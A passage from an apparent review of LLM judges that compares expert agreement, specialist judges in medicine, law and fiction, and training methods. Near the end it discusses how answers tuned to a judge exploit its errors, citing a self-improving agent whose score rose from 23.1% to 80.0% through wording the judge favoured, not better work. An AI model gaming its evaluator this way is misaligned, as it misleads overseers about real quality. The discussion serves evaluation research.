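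A majority vote at least produces a verdict that some experts hold, but it discards the minority's reasons and the strength of their objection. If two clinicians score a reply 5 for Safety and a third gives it a 1, the majority target is 5, even if the third clinician noticed a dangerous drug interaction. With few raters, a majority can also depend on one person. For most of the German benchmark, two physicians marked each answer, and a tenth physician voted when their marks produced no majority. The tenth physician's vote settled 2,537 of 18,000 labels, or 14%.

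Discussion between raters can correct simple mistakes before they become labels. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (Reese, Zeneli and colleagues, 2026) used discussion to build a test of how models respond to people with psychosis. Two raters answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of 64 replies, such as whether the reply validates a delusion. Their kappa was 0.80 before they discussed the remaining differences and agreed on labels. Kappa with the agreed labels was 0.75 for the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.74 for a majority vote of three judges. The three-judge vote reached 0.97 on whether the reply failed to suggest professional help but only 0.34 on whether it embellished the delusion.

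Labels agreed through discussion no longer show which cases were difficult, and they may reflect the view of the more persuasive person. The two raters in this study also had no clinical training, although clinicians helped write the questions and gave the raters guidance. Their high agreement shows that the questions were clear but doesn't establish that the answers were clinically right.

People who write clear rubric questions can also settle a clinical dispute that would otherwise be left to the raters. Reese and colleagues count any practical advice beyond a referral as a fault, because nobody has shown that language models can advise people with psychosis safely. On Jafari and colleagues' rubric, a detailed plan tailored to the person earns a 5 for Actionability. Raters could apply both rubrics with perfect consistency and still reach opposite verdicts on the same reply.

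A developer could instead build a separate judge for each rater. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 trained annotators, who compared pairs of chatbot replies and chose one or declared a tie. The method involved no training. The judge received a few of one person's earlier choices in its prompt, sometimes with that person's spoken reasons, and then predicted their next choices. With eight examples and reasons, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the person's choices about harmlessness 58.1% of the time, up from 48.2% without examples. For helpfulness, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 55.8%.

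Some of this improvement came from using the person's own examples, which worked better than someone else's by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness across all the settings tested. But the personalized judges did not significantly outperform a rule that ignores the replies and always guesses the person's most frequent choice. They also did worst on people who often disagreed with the consensus, whose views a separate judge is supposed to preserve. When someone disagreed with the majority, the judges predicted that person's choice about 36% of the time, barely more than the 33% expected from guessing among three options. The study by He and colleagues used models that are now old, and newer ones may do better.

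Even if personal judges were accurate, a clinic would still have to decide which one to follow. But the judges could help it find disputed replies. If judges modelled on A, B and C gave a reply 4, 4 and 2 for Boundaries, the clinic could send it to a person for review, whereas a single score of 3 would hide the dispute. Jafari and colleagues similarly recommend keeping the distribution of expert scores and stating which outlooks shaped a system.

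### What a ceiling of 77% means

Disagreement among experts limits how well any judge can appear to perform. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied this outside medicine, with experienced AI safety researchers who scored research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. For each of the benchmark's 92 pairs of proposals, a judge must pick the one the researchers preferred. The paper estimates that other researchers would match these labels 77% of the time. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time.

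Even 77% agreement took considerable selection. Before any discussion, researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, which discussion could fix, and others from real differences over whether a technique would work. Agreement rose to 68% after researchers discussed their differences in twos and Baig and colleagues kept only preferences held with strong confidence. The final step kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five.

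The 77% figure therefore applies to relatively clear cases. A developer who filtered therapy ratings the same way would get cleaner labels but lose many of the replies clinicians disagree about. In Jafari and colleagues' data, those replies were disproportionately about suicide, self-harm and psychosis.

The estimate also depends on how long the researchers spent on each proposal and how Baig and colleagues measured agreement. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. More time might raise the ceiling. To calculate the 77%, Baig and colleagues drew a separate researcher's score for each proposal in a pair. When the same researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%, but only 50 of the 92 pairs allowed this comparison.

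It is tempting to treat 77% as the highest score a judge could reach, but it isn't. Suppose each pair has one choice that experts would converge on with enough time, and that both the label and a second researcher find it with probability a, making independent mistakes. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.77.

The solution is a ≈ 0.87. A judge that always made the right choice would match the labels 87% of the time, ten points above the human figure, and would appear wrong on the other 13% of pairs. The limit is higher if the labels are more reliable than a typical researcher's choice, which is plausible after so much filtering. Fable 5's 60% would correspond to about 64% on perfect labels, so label noise explains little of its shortfall.

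The same arithmetic applies to training. If the reward is 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise, the right choice earns 0.87 on average and the wrong one 0.13. Because the right choice still earns more, random mistakes slow learning without changing what the judge learns. Systematic differences do change what it learns, since a judge trained mainly on psychiatrist C's ratings would learn C's standards. That judge would also look excellent when tested on more of C's ratings.

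Averaged labels can make a judge look better than the experts who produced them. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support, two experts had a kappa of only 0.40 with each other on whether replies showed a quality called "Endorse". Two LLM judges had kappas of at least 0.63 with the experts' average on all three qualities studied, but the study warns against concluding that the judges outperformed the experts. In the German benchmark, pairs of physicians had an average kappa of 0.61, while a single physician had 0.71 with the majority of the other nine. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had 0.69 with the majority of all ten, close to the level of a single physician but not above it.

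TheraJudge has no comparable human figure. Its typical error of 0.82 points on a single score might be nearly as good as a second clinician's or much worse. The 96% agreement doesn't show which, because it doesn't distinguish a 3 from a 5. A second clinician could provide the missing figure by scoring the test replies independently. At the pace Badawi and colleagues report, 200 conversations with ten replies each would take about 17 to 33 hours.

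## Judges trained for medicine, law and fiction

Rahman and colleagues trained TheraJudge with reinforcement learning on 8,000 scored replies. Teams in other fields have built specialist judges with supervised fine-tuning alone, sometimes from a handful of cases. In one large test in law, the best general models, which had no specialist training, beat every fine-tuned judge. It is therefore unclear whether reinforcement learning is needed, or whether specialist training helps at all.

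### PrecepTron

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) introduced PrecepTron, a 32-billion-parameter judge that scores free-text answers to clinical cases. The answers came from 160 clinicians and nine AI models, and 11 physicians had scored them, mostly for earlier studies. The team trained the open model Qwen3-32B on these answers using only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The target for each answer was the score the physicians had agreed on or, if they had not agreed, one physician's score picked at random.

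The training changed very little of the model. The team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + 2BA.

B has only 16 columns and A only 16 rows, so a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix requires training 160,000 numbers instead of 25 million. The result is a small add-on file called an adapter, and the team trained one for each scoring rubric.

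Training also used few cases, between 2 and 46 per task. Tasks with at least ten cases used 20% of them for training and the rest for testing, while the two smallest tasks each used two for training. One case can have many scored answers, however, and the two Landmark training cases supplied 93 in total.

The five tasks were:

- NEJM cases: lists of possible diagnoses for difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, scored 0, 2, 3, 4 or 5
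- Landmark cases: diagnostic reasoning, scored on a 19-point rubric
- Grey Matters cases: decisions about tests and treatment
- Healer cases: written consultation notes, scored out of 10
- Emergency cases: diagnoses for real patients at a Boston hospital, on the same scale as the NEJM cases

A judge agreed with the physicians if its score was within one point on the 0-to-5 scale, or within 10% of the maximum on the other tasks. The table gives this percentage, with quadratic-weighted kappa in brackets:

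| Task | Physicians with one another | Qwen3-32B, untrained | PrecepTron | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM | 92% (0.68) | 82% (0.55) | 92% (0.71) | 87% (0.65) | 74% (0.56) | 83% (0.62) |
| Landmark | 67% (0.92) | 46% (0.62) | 61% (0.80) | 30% (0.54) | 28% (0.48) | 68% (0.80) |
| Grey Matters | 95% (0.90) | 72% (0.75) | 80% (0.78) | 71% (0.86) | 84% (0.88) | 80% (0.88) |
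| Healer | 77% (0.83) | 76% (0.54) | 81% (0.80) | 75% (0.58) | 82% (0.81) | 78% (0.71) |
| Emergency | 88% (0.66) | 87% (0.68) | 91% (0.60) | 87% (0.72) | 91% (0.77) | 86% (0.73) |

Training raised percentage agreement on all five tasks, by 4 to 15 points. On three of them, PrecepTron matched or exceeded the physicians' agreement with one another. This comparison slightly favors PrecepTron, because the team compared its scores with settled or averaged scores but compared each physician's scores with those of other individual physicians.

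PrecepTron's lead over the general models depends on the statistic used. Averaged over the five tasks, it agreed with the physicians 81% of the time, compared with 79% for Gemini, but Gemini's average kappa was slightly higher (0.75 against 0.74). The more robust result is that a model small enough to run on one hospital processor performed about as well as the best of three much larger ones.

The percentages can also overstate how good a judge is. The physicians' scores on the NEJM cases averaged about 4.4 out of 5, so no more than about a fifth of them were 2 or lower. A judge that gave every answer a 4 would be within one point of all the other scores, so it would agree about 80% of the time without reading the answers. Untrained Qwen3-32B agreed 82% of the time, which is hardly better. The rise in kappa from 0.55 to 0.71 is better evidence that training improved the judge.

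On the Landmark cases, strict scoring explains much of GPT-5's and Claude's low agreement with the physicians. Their average scores were 59% and 57% of the maximum, against 74% for the physicians. A judge that ranked the answers as the physicians did but scored each one 15 points too low would always miss the 10% tolerance. Gemini's average matched the physicians', and it had the highest agreement. Averaging the three models' scores gave only 44% agreement, because two of the three were too strict. Buckley and colleagues gave the general models the published rubrics but no scored examples, so they did not test how much a simple correction would have helped.

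### The fall in kappa on emergency cases

On the emergency cases, training raised agreement from 87% to 91% but lowered kappa from 0.68 to 0.60. This can happen when a judge makes fewer but larger errors. Suppose a judge is two points off on two answers out of ten and right on the rest. Its agreement is 80%, and its squared errors add up to 8. If training leaves it four points off on one answer and right on the rest, its agreement rises to 90%, but its squared errors add up to 16. A hospital would probably prefer the judge as it was before training. The fall in kappa may be smaller than it looks, since kappa averaged 0.63 when the team repeated the training three times.

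To keep the judge from simply giving the most common scores, Buckley and colleagues sorted the training answers into low, middle and high thirds of the scale and repeated those in the smaller groups until the groups were equal, with a limit of five times a group's original size. They tested this balanced resampling over three training runs:

| Task | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
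| NEJM | 95% (0.74) | 93% (0.73) |
| Landmark | 64% (0.81) | 60% (0.81) |
| Grey Matters | 77% (0.78) | 79% (0.76) |
| Healer | 77% (0.51) | 79% (0.72) |
| Emergency | 93% (0.63) | 91% (0.63) |

Balancing made a large difference only on the Healer cases, though the team credits it with much of the judge's success. Without it, the judge drifted toward the most common scores on those cases. On three tasks, the unbalanced version had slightly higher percentage agreement and almost the same kappa.

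Balancing might still suit a therapy judge, because the therapy ratings for Safety are lopsided too. Repeating the few unsafe replies would give them more weight in training, but it would not add new kinds of unsafe reply. This is presumably why the team recommends collecting answers from both weak and strong models for new tasks.

### Examples in the prompt

A hospital could use the physicians' scores to improve the prompt instead of training the model. Buckley and colleagues tested two ways of doing this with Qwen3-32B, using the same training cases. One added five scored answers to the prompt. The other used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the version whose scores are closest to the experts'. Neither helped consistently. The five examples lowered agreement on the Healer cases from 76% to 67%, and GEPA lowered it on the Grey Matters cases from 72% to 63%.

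These results are a good reason to train an open model rather than prompt it. They are weaker evidence about frontier models, which the team did not test in this way and which may make better use of examples.

Some test sets also contain very few cases. The Landmark test has 185 answers but only four cases, and the Grey Matters test has three cases. The published confidence intervals assume that the scored answers are independent, so they probably understate how much agreement could change on new cases.

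A judge might learn the shortcut that answers in the style of a language model usually score well, which could also explain some of TheraJudge's results. To check for this, the team retrained the Landmark adapter on human-written answers only and found no sign that the original adapter had relied on style.

### Swapping the panel

An adapter learns one panel's standards, including its biases. Buckley and colleagues suggest using this to test whether a published study's conclusion depends on who graded the answers. A researcher could train a second adapter on scores from specialists instead of generalists, or from local physicians instead of a national panel, then rescore every answer in the study and see whether the conclusion changes.

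They propose the swap but have not carried it out. They recommend starting a new task with 50 to 100 scored answers, so a second panel would be feasible. The researcher would also need to train each adapter several times, because agreement varied by up to about two points between otherwise identical runs. The panel also has to use the whole scale, which Psychiatrist C in Jafari and colleagues' study did not do for Boundaries.

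The team used PrecepTron to rescore the answers from five published studies, leaving out the training cases, and reproduced the studies' main findings, including that GPT-4 did at least as well as physicians who had only conventional resources. Because PrecepTron had learned from the studies' own graders, this shows that it can stand in for those graders. As the team acknowledges, it is not independent evidence that they graded well.

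A judge that is inexpensive to run also makes new experiments possible. The team gave GPT-5 only the opening words of 50 recent NEJM cases and had PrecepTron score its guesses. With 50 tokens or fewer, or about 40 of the 1,080 words in a typical case, GPT-5 named the correct diagnosis in 42% of cases when it could list ten and in 12% when it could give only one. In one case, after reading that a 19-year-old woman had been admitted, it listed the correct diagnosis, a type of brain inflammation, first.

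The judge appears to have made a mistake in one published example. A 70-year-old woman had a hole between the esophagus and the sac around the heart, caused by a heart procedure. GPT-5 suggested an overactive thyroid and two heart rhythm disorders, and PrecepTron gave this list a 5, the score for a list that contains the right diagnosis. Buckley and colleagues call this borderline and suggest that the judge may have learned leniency from its physicians.

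### Yes-or-no criteria in ClinConsensus

A second medical judge is smaller but was trained on many more labels. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 2,500 Chinese-language cases, each with 30 pass-or-fail criteria. They used SFT to train Qwen3-8B on 52,209 decisions by physicians about answers from 12 models, then tested it on 82,500 decisions about answers from 11 other models.

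Their measure, macro-F1, treats "met" and "not met" equally. For each of the two verdicts,

F1 = 2c / (2c + f + m),

where c counts the correct uses of that verdict, f the false ones and m the missed ones. Macro-F1 is the average of the two values. Two separate groups of physicians labelled the test answers:

| Judge | Agreement with group 1 (mostly residents) | Agreement with group 2 (mostly attending physicians) | Average |
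|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 | 0.759 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.782 | 0.771 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-8B with SFT | 0.844 | 0.808 | 0.826 |

The two groups agreed with each other at about 0.77, which was lower than the trained judge's agreement with either group. As in *TASTE*, noise in the labels can produce this result.

GPT-5.1 did worse than a small untrained model mainly because it was too strict. It marked 37% of the criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51% and 54%. If macro-F1 is close to plain accuracy here, roughly four fifths of its disagreements with group 1 were over criteria that the physicians accepted and it rejected. Training therefore had to prevent excessive strictness, which is easy, as well as teach the harder skill of telling which criteria are met.

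Zheng and colleagues still use GPT-5.1 for the benchmark's official scores. They prefer a grader that has not learned from their own physicians' labels, and they think its strictness guards against inflated results. The choice changes the ranking of the 11 models somewhat, since the two judges' top fives share four models.

The ClinConsensus test has the opposite weakness to TheraJudge's. It used answers from new systems, but probably to cases the judge was trained on, because the physicians labelled all 23 models' answers to the same 250 cases. If so, the training data already included each test criterion applied to other answers, and the judge might do less well on a new case.

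### Two datasets named LegalRewardBench

In law, two unrelated datasets share the name LegalRewardBench. One covers Chinese law and has human-checked labels. The other covers criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, and its labels come from language models.

*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a Chinese dataset, released in October, of 1,331 pairs of answers to tasks that range from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. Annotators with legal knowledge wrote a rubric for each task, and a rule or a proprietary model scored the answers. A person then checked which answer was better, and the team kept the pair only if the person agreed with the automatic scores. This makes the labels cleaner but probably also favours judges that score answers as the proprietary model does.

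Claude Opus 4.7, a general model with no additional legal training, picked the better answer 86.9% of the time. The best fine-tuned judge reached 78.3%, behind 14 general models. LegalOne-8B, which was trained for legal work, reached 74.7%, so skill at legal tasks did not make it an especially good judge of legal answers.

It would be easy to conclude that fine-tuning harms legal judgment. But the fine-tuned judges were small, and their developers had trained them mostly on general preferences. Next to general models of the same family and size, most of them look slightly better:

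| Starting model | Untrained | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7% | 78.1% (Skywork-Reward-V2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.4% | 70.9% (Skywork-Reward-V2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.4% | 67.0% (older Skywork-Reward) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.8% | 68.2% (RM-R1) |

General preference training was worth two or three points at best, while a larger and newer model was worth about ten.

Showing the judge a correct reference answer also helped more than fine-tuning. It raised Claude's score from 86.9% to 91.8% and that of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 77.8% to 86.1%. Reference answers suit law because a question about a statute often has a definite answer. Asking models to write their own rubric before judging did not consistently help, and it lowered Kimi-K2.5's score by nearly nine points.

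Huang and colleagues then trained legal judges of their own on 39,000 pairs. GPT-5.2 had labelled these by comparing each answer with a reference. The team used the same pairs to train a Bradley–Terry reward model and, separately, a judge with GRPO:

| Starting model | Untrained | Bradley–Terry | GRPO | Untrained, with a reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7% | 73.0% | 79.0% | 82.3% |
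| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.8% | 72.6% | 70.8% | 71.1% |

GRPO helped both models, but the better method depended on the starting model. Bradley–Terry training lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy and left it unable to reason before answering. The loss of reasoning is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop, since the untrained Qwen3-8B did slightly better with its reasoning turned off. The team concludes that a developer is better off using a strong general model with a good prompt, and for Chinese law that seems right at present.

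### Victorian criminal law

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) introduces the other LegalRewardBench, built from 100 expert-written questions about Victorian criminal law. Each question came with ten passages of legal text. One passage contained the answer in half of the versions, and none did in the rest, where the right response was to decline to answer. Four language models answered the questions, another labelled the answers, and fixed rules turned the labels into 1,220 preference pairs. When three further models relabelled all the answers, 92% of the preferences stayed the same. No lawyer checked the labels, so this figure shows how consistent the models were with each other, not whether experts would agree with them.

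The judges in this study don't write a verdict. They score an answer by how probable the model finds it:

score = (1/T) Σₜ log p(token t),

where T is the number of tokens. Dividing by T matters because a plain sum penalizes length. If every token has a probability of one half, the sum is about −7 for a 10-token refusal and −69 for a 100-token answer.

The training pairs had a similar problem. Refusals averaged about 11 tokens and the answers paired with them about 100, so the judge could learn to judge by length instead of evidence. Training the 8-billion-parameter model Ministral on the original pairs with DPO raised its accuracy from 59.3% to only 61.9%. The team then had Ministral lengthen the short responses, and training on the revised pairs raised accuracy to 81.8%.

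They also compared DPO with SFT on an identical set of 2,540 pairs, some legal and some general:

| Test | Untrained | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victorian law | 56.4% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| General questions | 56.8% | 60.3% | 72.7% |

SFT lost by a wide margin, but the SFT model had only learned to write the preferred answer. It never saw the rejected one or practised judging, whereas PrecepTron and the ClinConsensus judge learned to reproduce verdicts. DPO trained directly on the difference in probability that the test measures. The result is good evidence that a model needs to see bad answers to learn to score them. It only weakly indicates how well SFT on expert verdicts would work.

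The 91.7% is probably also too high. About 88% of the legal test pairs depend on whether to answer at all, and the same model rewrote responses for both training and testing with the same instructions, so the judge may have learned to recognize the rewriting. Gains were smaller on tests of American law, which avoid this problem. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions about housing statutes rose from 54.2% to 70.4%. The untrained model had answered "yes" to almost every question, while the trained one could partly distinguish when the answer was "yes" and when it was "no". The 4.3-point gain on bar exam questions could easily be chance, since the test had only 117 questions.

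### Separate rewards for style, content and reasoning

Both legal datasets reduce each comparison to one preferred answer. Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, instead worked with legal experts to divide the quality of a Chinese legal answer into three parts and score each separately:

- Style compares the wording with 1,000 real court judgments, using measures such as sentence length, legal vocabulary and the share of conjunctions.
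- Element covers the people involved, the facts, the statutes and the decision. A language model scores each of the four from 0 to 1.
- Chain covers the reasoning: whether the steps are in order, complete, correct and free of repetition. A rule scores it when the task prescribes the steps, and a language model does so otherwise.

The team used these scores to build preference pairs and trained one Bradley–Terry reward model for each part, starting from Qwen3-8B. For Style, they tested how often a judge preferred a genuine text to a generated one. For the other parts, each judge chose the best of five candidate answers, and the table gives the quality of its choices:

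| Judge | Style | Element | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice or average candidate | 50.0 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| The original scoring rules | 79.0 | 60.3 | 47.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, a general reward model | 78.5 | 68.0 | 50.2 |
| Separate LexReward models | 81.8 | 66.3 | 50.5 |
| The three LexReward models merged into one | 69.8 | 65.8 | 46.8 |

The separate models outperformed the rules that had produced their training data, perhaps because a learned score can distinguish between two answers that a coarse rule scores equally. Compared with a general reward model of the same size, legal training raised scores by three points on Style, lowered them by almost two on Element and made no real difference on Chain. Cai and colleagues note that their models used much less data, with only 2,244 pairs for Element, so specialist training seems efficient. However, a developer who can download the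 general model gets nearly the same result without having to train one.

The separate models performed better than a merged one, which the team made by adding together the changes that training had made to each model's weights. The merged model did almost as well on Element but lost 12 points on Style and most of the gain on Chain. This suggests that a developer who trains separate judges for Safety and Empathy shouldn't expect to merge them afterwards without losing performance. A single judge can still learn to score several dimensions, as TheraJudge did by training on all seven together from the start.

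### Fiction

Fiction has no reference answers, and readers disagree about it more than physicians do about diagnoses, but many readers' opinions are freely available. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used Reddit votes on stories to build 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs. The best judge not trained on these pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the readers 73% of the time. After training, a Bradley–Terry reward model and a judge that generates its verdict both reached 78%.

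For *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), professional screenwriters chose the better continuation in more than 4,000 pairs of stories. They had not explained their choices, so the team asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the same pairs and write out its reasoning. The team kept the reasoning only when Gemini agreed with the screenwriter whichever story came first, which left about 1,400 pairs for SFT. They then trained the judge with GRPO on the remaining pairs, along with others on which several strong models agreed. A correct choice earned +1 and a wrong one −1.

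The test was 500 new pairs judged by screenwriters:

| Starting model | Bradley–Terry | SFT | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.8% | 58.2% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.2% | 61.8% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 54.1% | 63.1% | 68.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 60.0% and Claude 4 Sonnet 62.0%. With 500 pairs, each figure is uncertain by about four points either way. But scores rose by 5 to 6 points after GRPO at all three sizes, so GRPO very likely helped.

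It is unclear how much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. The SFT judge saw only the pairs on which Gemini and the screenwriters agreed, so it could learn little about where professional taste differs from Gemini's. The GRPO data also included all the pairs on which they disagreed. SFT on those pairs might have produced some of the improvement, although the team would have needed another source of written reasoning for them.

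Li and colleagues also changed the reward according to how confident the judge was:

| Verdict | Confident | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Wrong | −1.5 | −1.0 |

The change was meant to focus training on confident mistakes and uncertain correct verdicts. But it also affects groups in which every verdict is correct, which would otherwise provide no training signal. If two of four correct verdicts are confident and two are uncertain, the mean reward is 1.0. The confident ones then have an advantage of −0.5, so training makes them less likely even though they are correct. Some of this effect may help keep the judge exploring, but developers who want stable scores should be wary of it.

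*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model called StoryReward on about 100,000 pairs of stories in Chinese and English. Only about 6,000 pairs were labelled from readers' behaviour, with the story that more people had read or upvoted counted as better. About 30,000 set a human-written story against a version that a language model had deliberately damaged, for example by changing its ending. In another 10,000, a model wrote two continuations of a story, one after seeing the human author's continuation and one without seeing it, and the first counted as better. A language model chose the better story in most of the remaining pairs. The team checked the assumptions behind the damaged and continued stories on 20 examples each.

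The test asks a judge to pick the best of four stories, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Language models proposed most of the test labels, and people verified them. The table groups the test by the quality that most clearly set the best story apart:

| Quality | Qwen3-8B, untrained | GPT-4o | StoryReward (from Qwen3-8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 55.8% | 63.4% | 77.5% |
| Creativity | 53.1% | 63.7% | 78.8% |
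| Characterization | 47.0% | 66.0% | 71.6% |
| Fluency | 60.4% | 73.3% | 74.2% |
| Relevance | 48.5% | 67.6% | 69.1% |
| Average | 53.5% | 66.3% | 75.0% |

StoryReward beat GPT-4o by about 15 points on creativity and 14 on coherence, but by only about one point on fluency and relevance. A general model can already judge whether a story is fluent and follows its premise. Training helped most with qualities that are harder to describe in an instruction. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might narrow the gap.

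### Labels, methods and gains

The studies used different tests, so their gains aren't directly comparable. Set side by side, they still show how little the number of labels predicts the result:

| Study | Source of the labels | Amount of training data | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckley and colleagues, medicine | Physicians' scores | 2 to 46 cases per task | SFT | Up 4 to 15 points |
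| Zheng and colleagues, medicine | Physicians' yes-or-no decisions | 52,209 decisions | SFT | 0.777 to 0.826 |
| Huang and colleagues, Chinese law | GPT-5.2 with reference answers | 39,000 pairs | GRPO | Up 3 to 5 points |
| Franzone and colleagues, Victorian law | Language models | 2,540 pairs | DPO | 56.4% to 91.7% |
| Cai and colleagues, Chinese law | Rules and a language model | 2,244 pairs for Element | Bradley–Terry | Close to a general reward model |
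| Fein and colleagues, fiction | Readers' votes | 43,827 pairs | Bradley–Terry or generated verdicts | 78%, against 73% for the best untrained judge |
| Li and colleagues, fiction | Screenwriters and agreement between models | Over 4,000 expert pairs, plus others | SFT, then GRPO | 63.1% after SFT, 68.3% after GRPO |
| Xia and colleagues, fiction | Mostly constructed or chosen by models | About 100,000 pairs | Reward model | 53.5% to 75.0% |

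The two largest gains were in Victorian law and in *StoryAlign*, where language models helped label both the training pairs and the test, so some of what those judges learned may be the models' habits. When the test labels were experts' own judgments, the gains were mostly between 4 and 15 points. PrecepTron gained 15 points from just 93 scored answers, which suggests that a small set of scores from the right experts can be more useful than a large set of substitutes for them.

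None of these studies isolates the effect of training a judge by reinforcement learning rather than SFT. That would require two judges with the same starting model and the same expert labels, one trained by SFT to reproduce the experts' verdicts and the other by reinforcement learning on its own sampled verdicts. Buckley and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues and Xia and colleagues used no reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues compared GRPO with Bradley–Terry training on the same data but had no SFT judge. Franzone and colleagues compared SFT with DPO on the same data, but their SFT model learned to write answers, and DPO used fixed pairs. Li and colleagues used different data at each training stage.

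The closest matches are still TheraJudge, which beat its SFT baseline on the same therapy ratings, and JudgeLRM, which beat its SFT baseline on labels from GPT-4. Both results favour reinforcement learning. But PrecepTron reached physicians' level of agreement on some tasks without it, so it is sensible to start with SFT and add GRPO if the SFT judge falls short.

The medical data would allow a direct test, because Buckley and colleagues have released 7,395 of the physicians' scores along with their training code. Another team could train Qwen3-32B on the same Healer notes with GRPO, basing the reward on the distance from the physicians' score, and compare the result with PrecepTron on the same held-out cases. The Healer rubric has ten points, so a reward that distinguishes small errors from large ones should be more likely to show an advantage there than on a yes-or-no criterion.

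## Whether agreement survives when answers are tuned to the judge

So far, the judges have mostly scored answers written without regard to the judges' scores. Developers also use judges to improve answers. A system can write several answers and keep the one with the highest score, revise an answer until its score rises, or train on the scores. These methods favour good answers, but they also favour answers that the judge overrates. A judge can therefore agree well with experts on a fixed test set but much less well on the answers it helped to produce.

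### Random and consistent errors

Suppose a system writes eight replies to a message and keeps the one the judge scores highest. If the replies' true quality and the judge's errors both have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, are normally distributed and are unrelated, the chosen reply will score about 1.0 point above the average reply but will be only 0.5 points better. The share of the apparent gain that is real is

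V_q / (V_q + V_e),

where V_q is the variance of quality among the replies and V_e is the variance of the judge's errors. With sixteen replies, the chosen one is 0.62 points better than average but scores 1.25 points higher. More choice improves the reply, but the judge also overrates it more.

Random errors in the judge's scores exaggerate an improvement without reversing it. Consistent errors are worse, because a system can produce more of whatever the judge overrates. For example, a system tuned to GPT-4o might learn to open every reply with the kind of stock phrase that GPT-4o seemed to overrate for Empathy in the earlier sample conversation. Quality would fall if such phrases displaced useful advice.

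*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving agent whose score rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the optimizer had found wording that the judge rewarded, but the agent's work had not become more precise. In the same project, the researchers spent six rounds refining the prompt of a code-quality judge, but the judge came to fit the ten cases used for tuning rather than human judgment in general.

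### Choosing among several replies

*PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well reward models and LLM judges choose between replies in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured therapy that works on a person's thoughts and habits. The benchmark covers 118 cases of six sessions each. A judge must pick the counsellor's original reply over one that a language model wrote with a subtle, deliberate flaw. In a harder version, it must pick the original over four flawed replies at once.

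The best reward model chose correctly 86.5% of the time with one flawed reply to reject and 67.0% with four. For the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 78.6% to 55.8%. Much of the drop comes from having more comparisons to get right, since a judge that is right on 86.5% of independent comparisons would get four in a row right only 56% of the time. Still, accuracy on pairs overstates how reliably a judge will pick the best of many drafts.

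Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a high rank on PRMB predicts better results in use. Four language models each wrote 16 replies to new counselling prompts, and each reward model selected the reply it scored highest. The reward models' ranks on PRMB correlated at 0.70 with the quality of the replies they selected, compared with 0.63 for ranks on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark. The published p-values imply that only nine reward models were tested, so this difference is very weak evidence that PRMB is the better predictor.

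The measure of "quality" here, BERTScore, is also weak. It compares a reply's wording and meaning with a counsellor's reference reply, so a good reply that took a different approach would score poorly. The benchmark also treats counsellors' replies as the correct choices, so both measures favour the same kind of answer. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that BERTScore doesn't fully capture whether a reply is therapeutically appropriate. Their design can show which reward models choose replies closest to a counsellor's, but not whether an expert would find those replies better.

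### Eight rounds of revision

Rahman and colleagues built TheraJudge to improve replies as well as to score them. Their system, TheraAgent, starts with a reply from Llama 3.1-8B and repeats four steps:

1. TheraJudge scores the reply on the seven dimensions.
2. A Critic identifies specific problems, such as an impersonal tone.
3. A Coach suggests changes for each dimension that scored below 5.
4. A Therapist, again Llama 3.1-8B, rewrites the reply.

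The Critic and the Coach are both Qwen2.5-7B with different instructions. The cycle runs for up to eight rounds and stops early if the scores level off or pass a threshold. The system then returns the best draft, presumably the one TheraJudge scored highest. No model's weights change, so each reply gets only a few chances to drift toward something TheraJudge overrates, whereas a model trained on the scores would get many thousands.

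A clinician rated 267 replies before and after revision, without knowing which version was which. "Low" in the table means a rating of 3 or less, and a low rating "recovered" if the revised reply scored above 3:

| Dimension | Before | After | Gain | Low before | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 3.77 | 4.17 | +0.40 | 31.5% | 76.2% |
| Informativeness | 3.94 | 4.57 | +0.63 | 18.4% | 95.9% |
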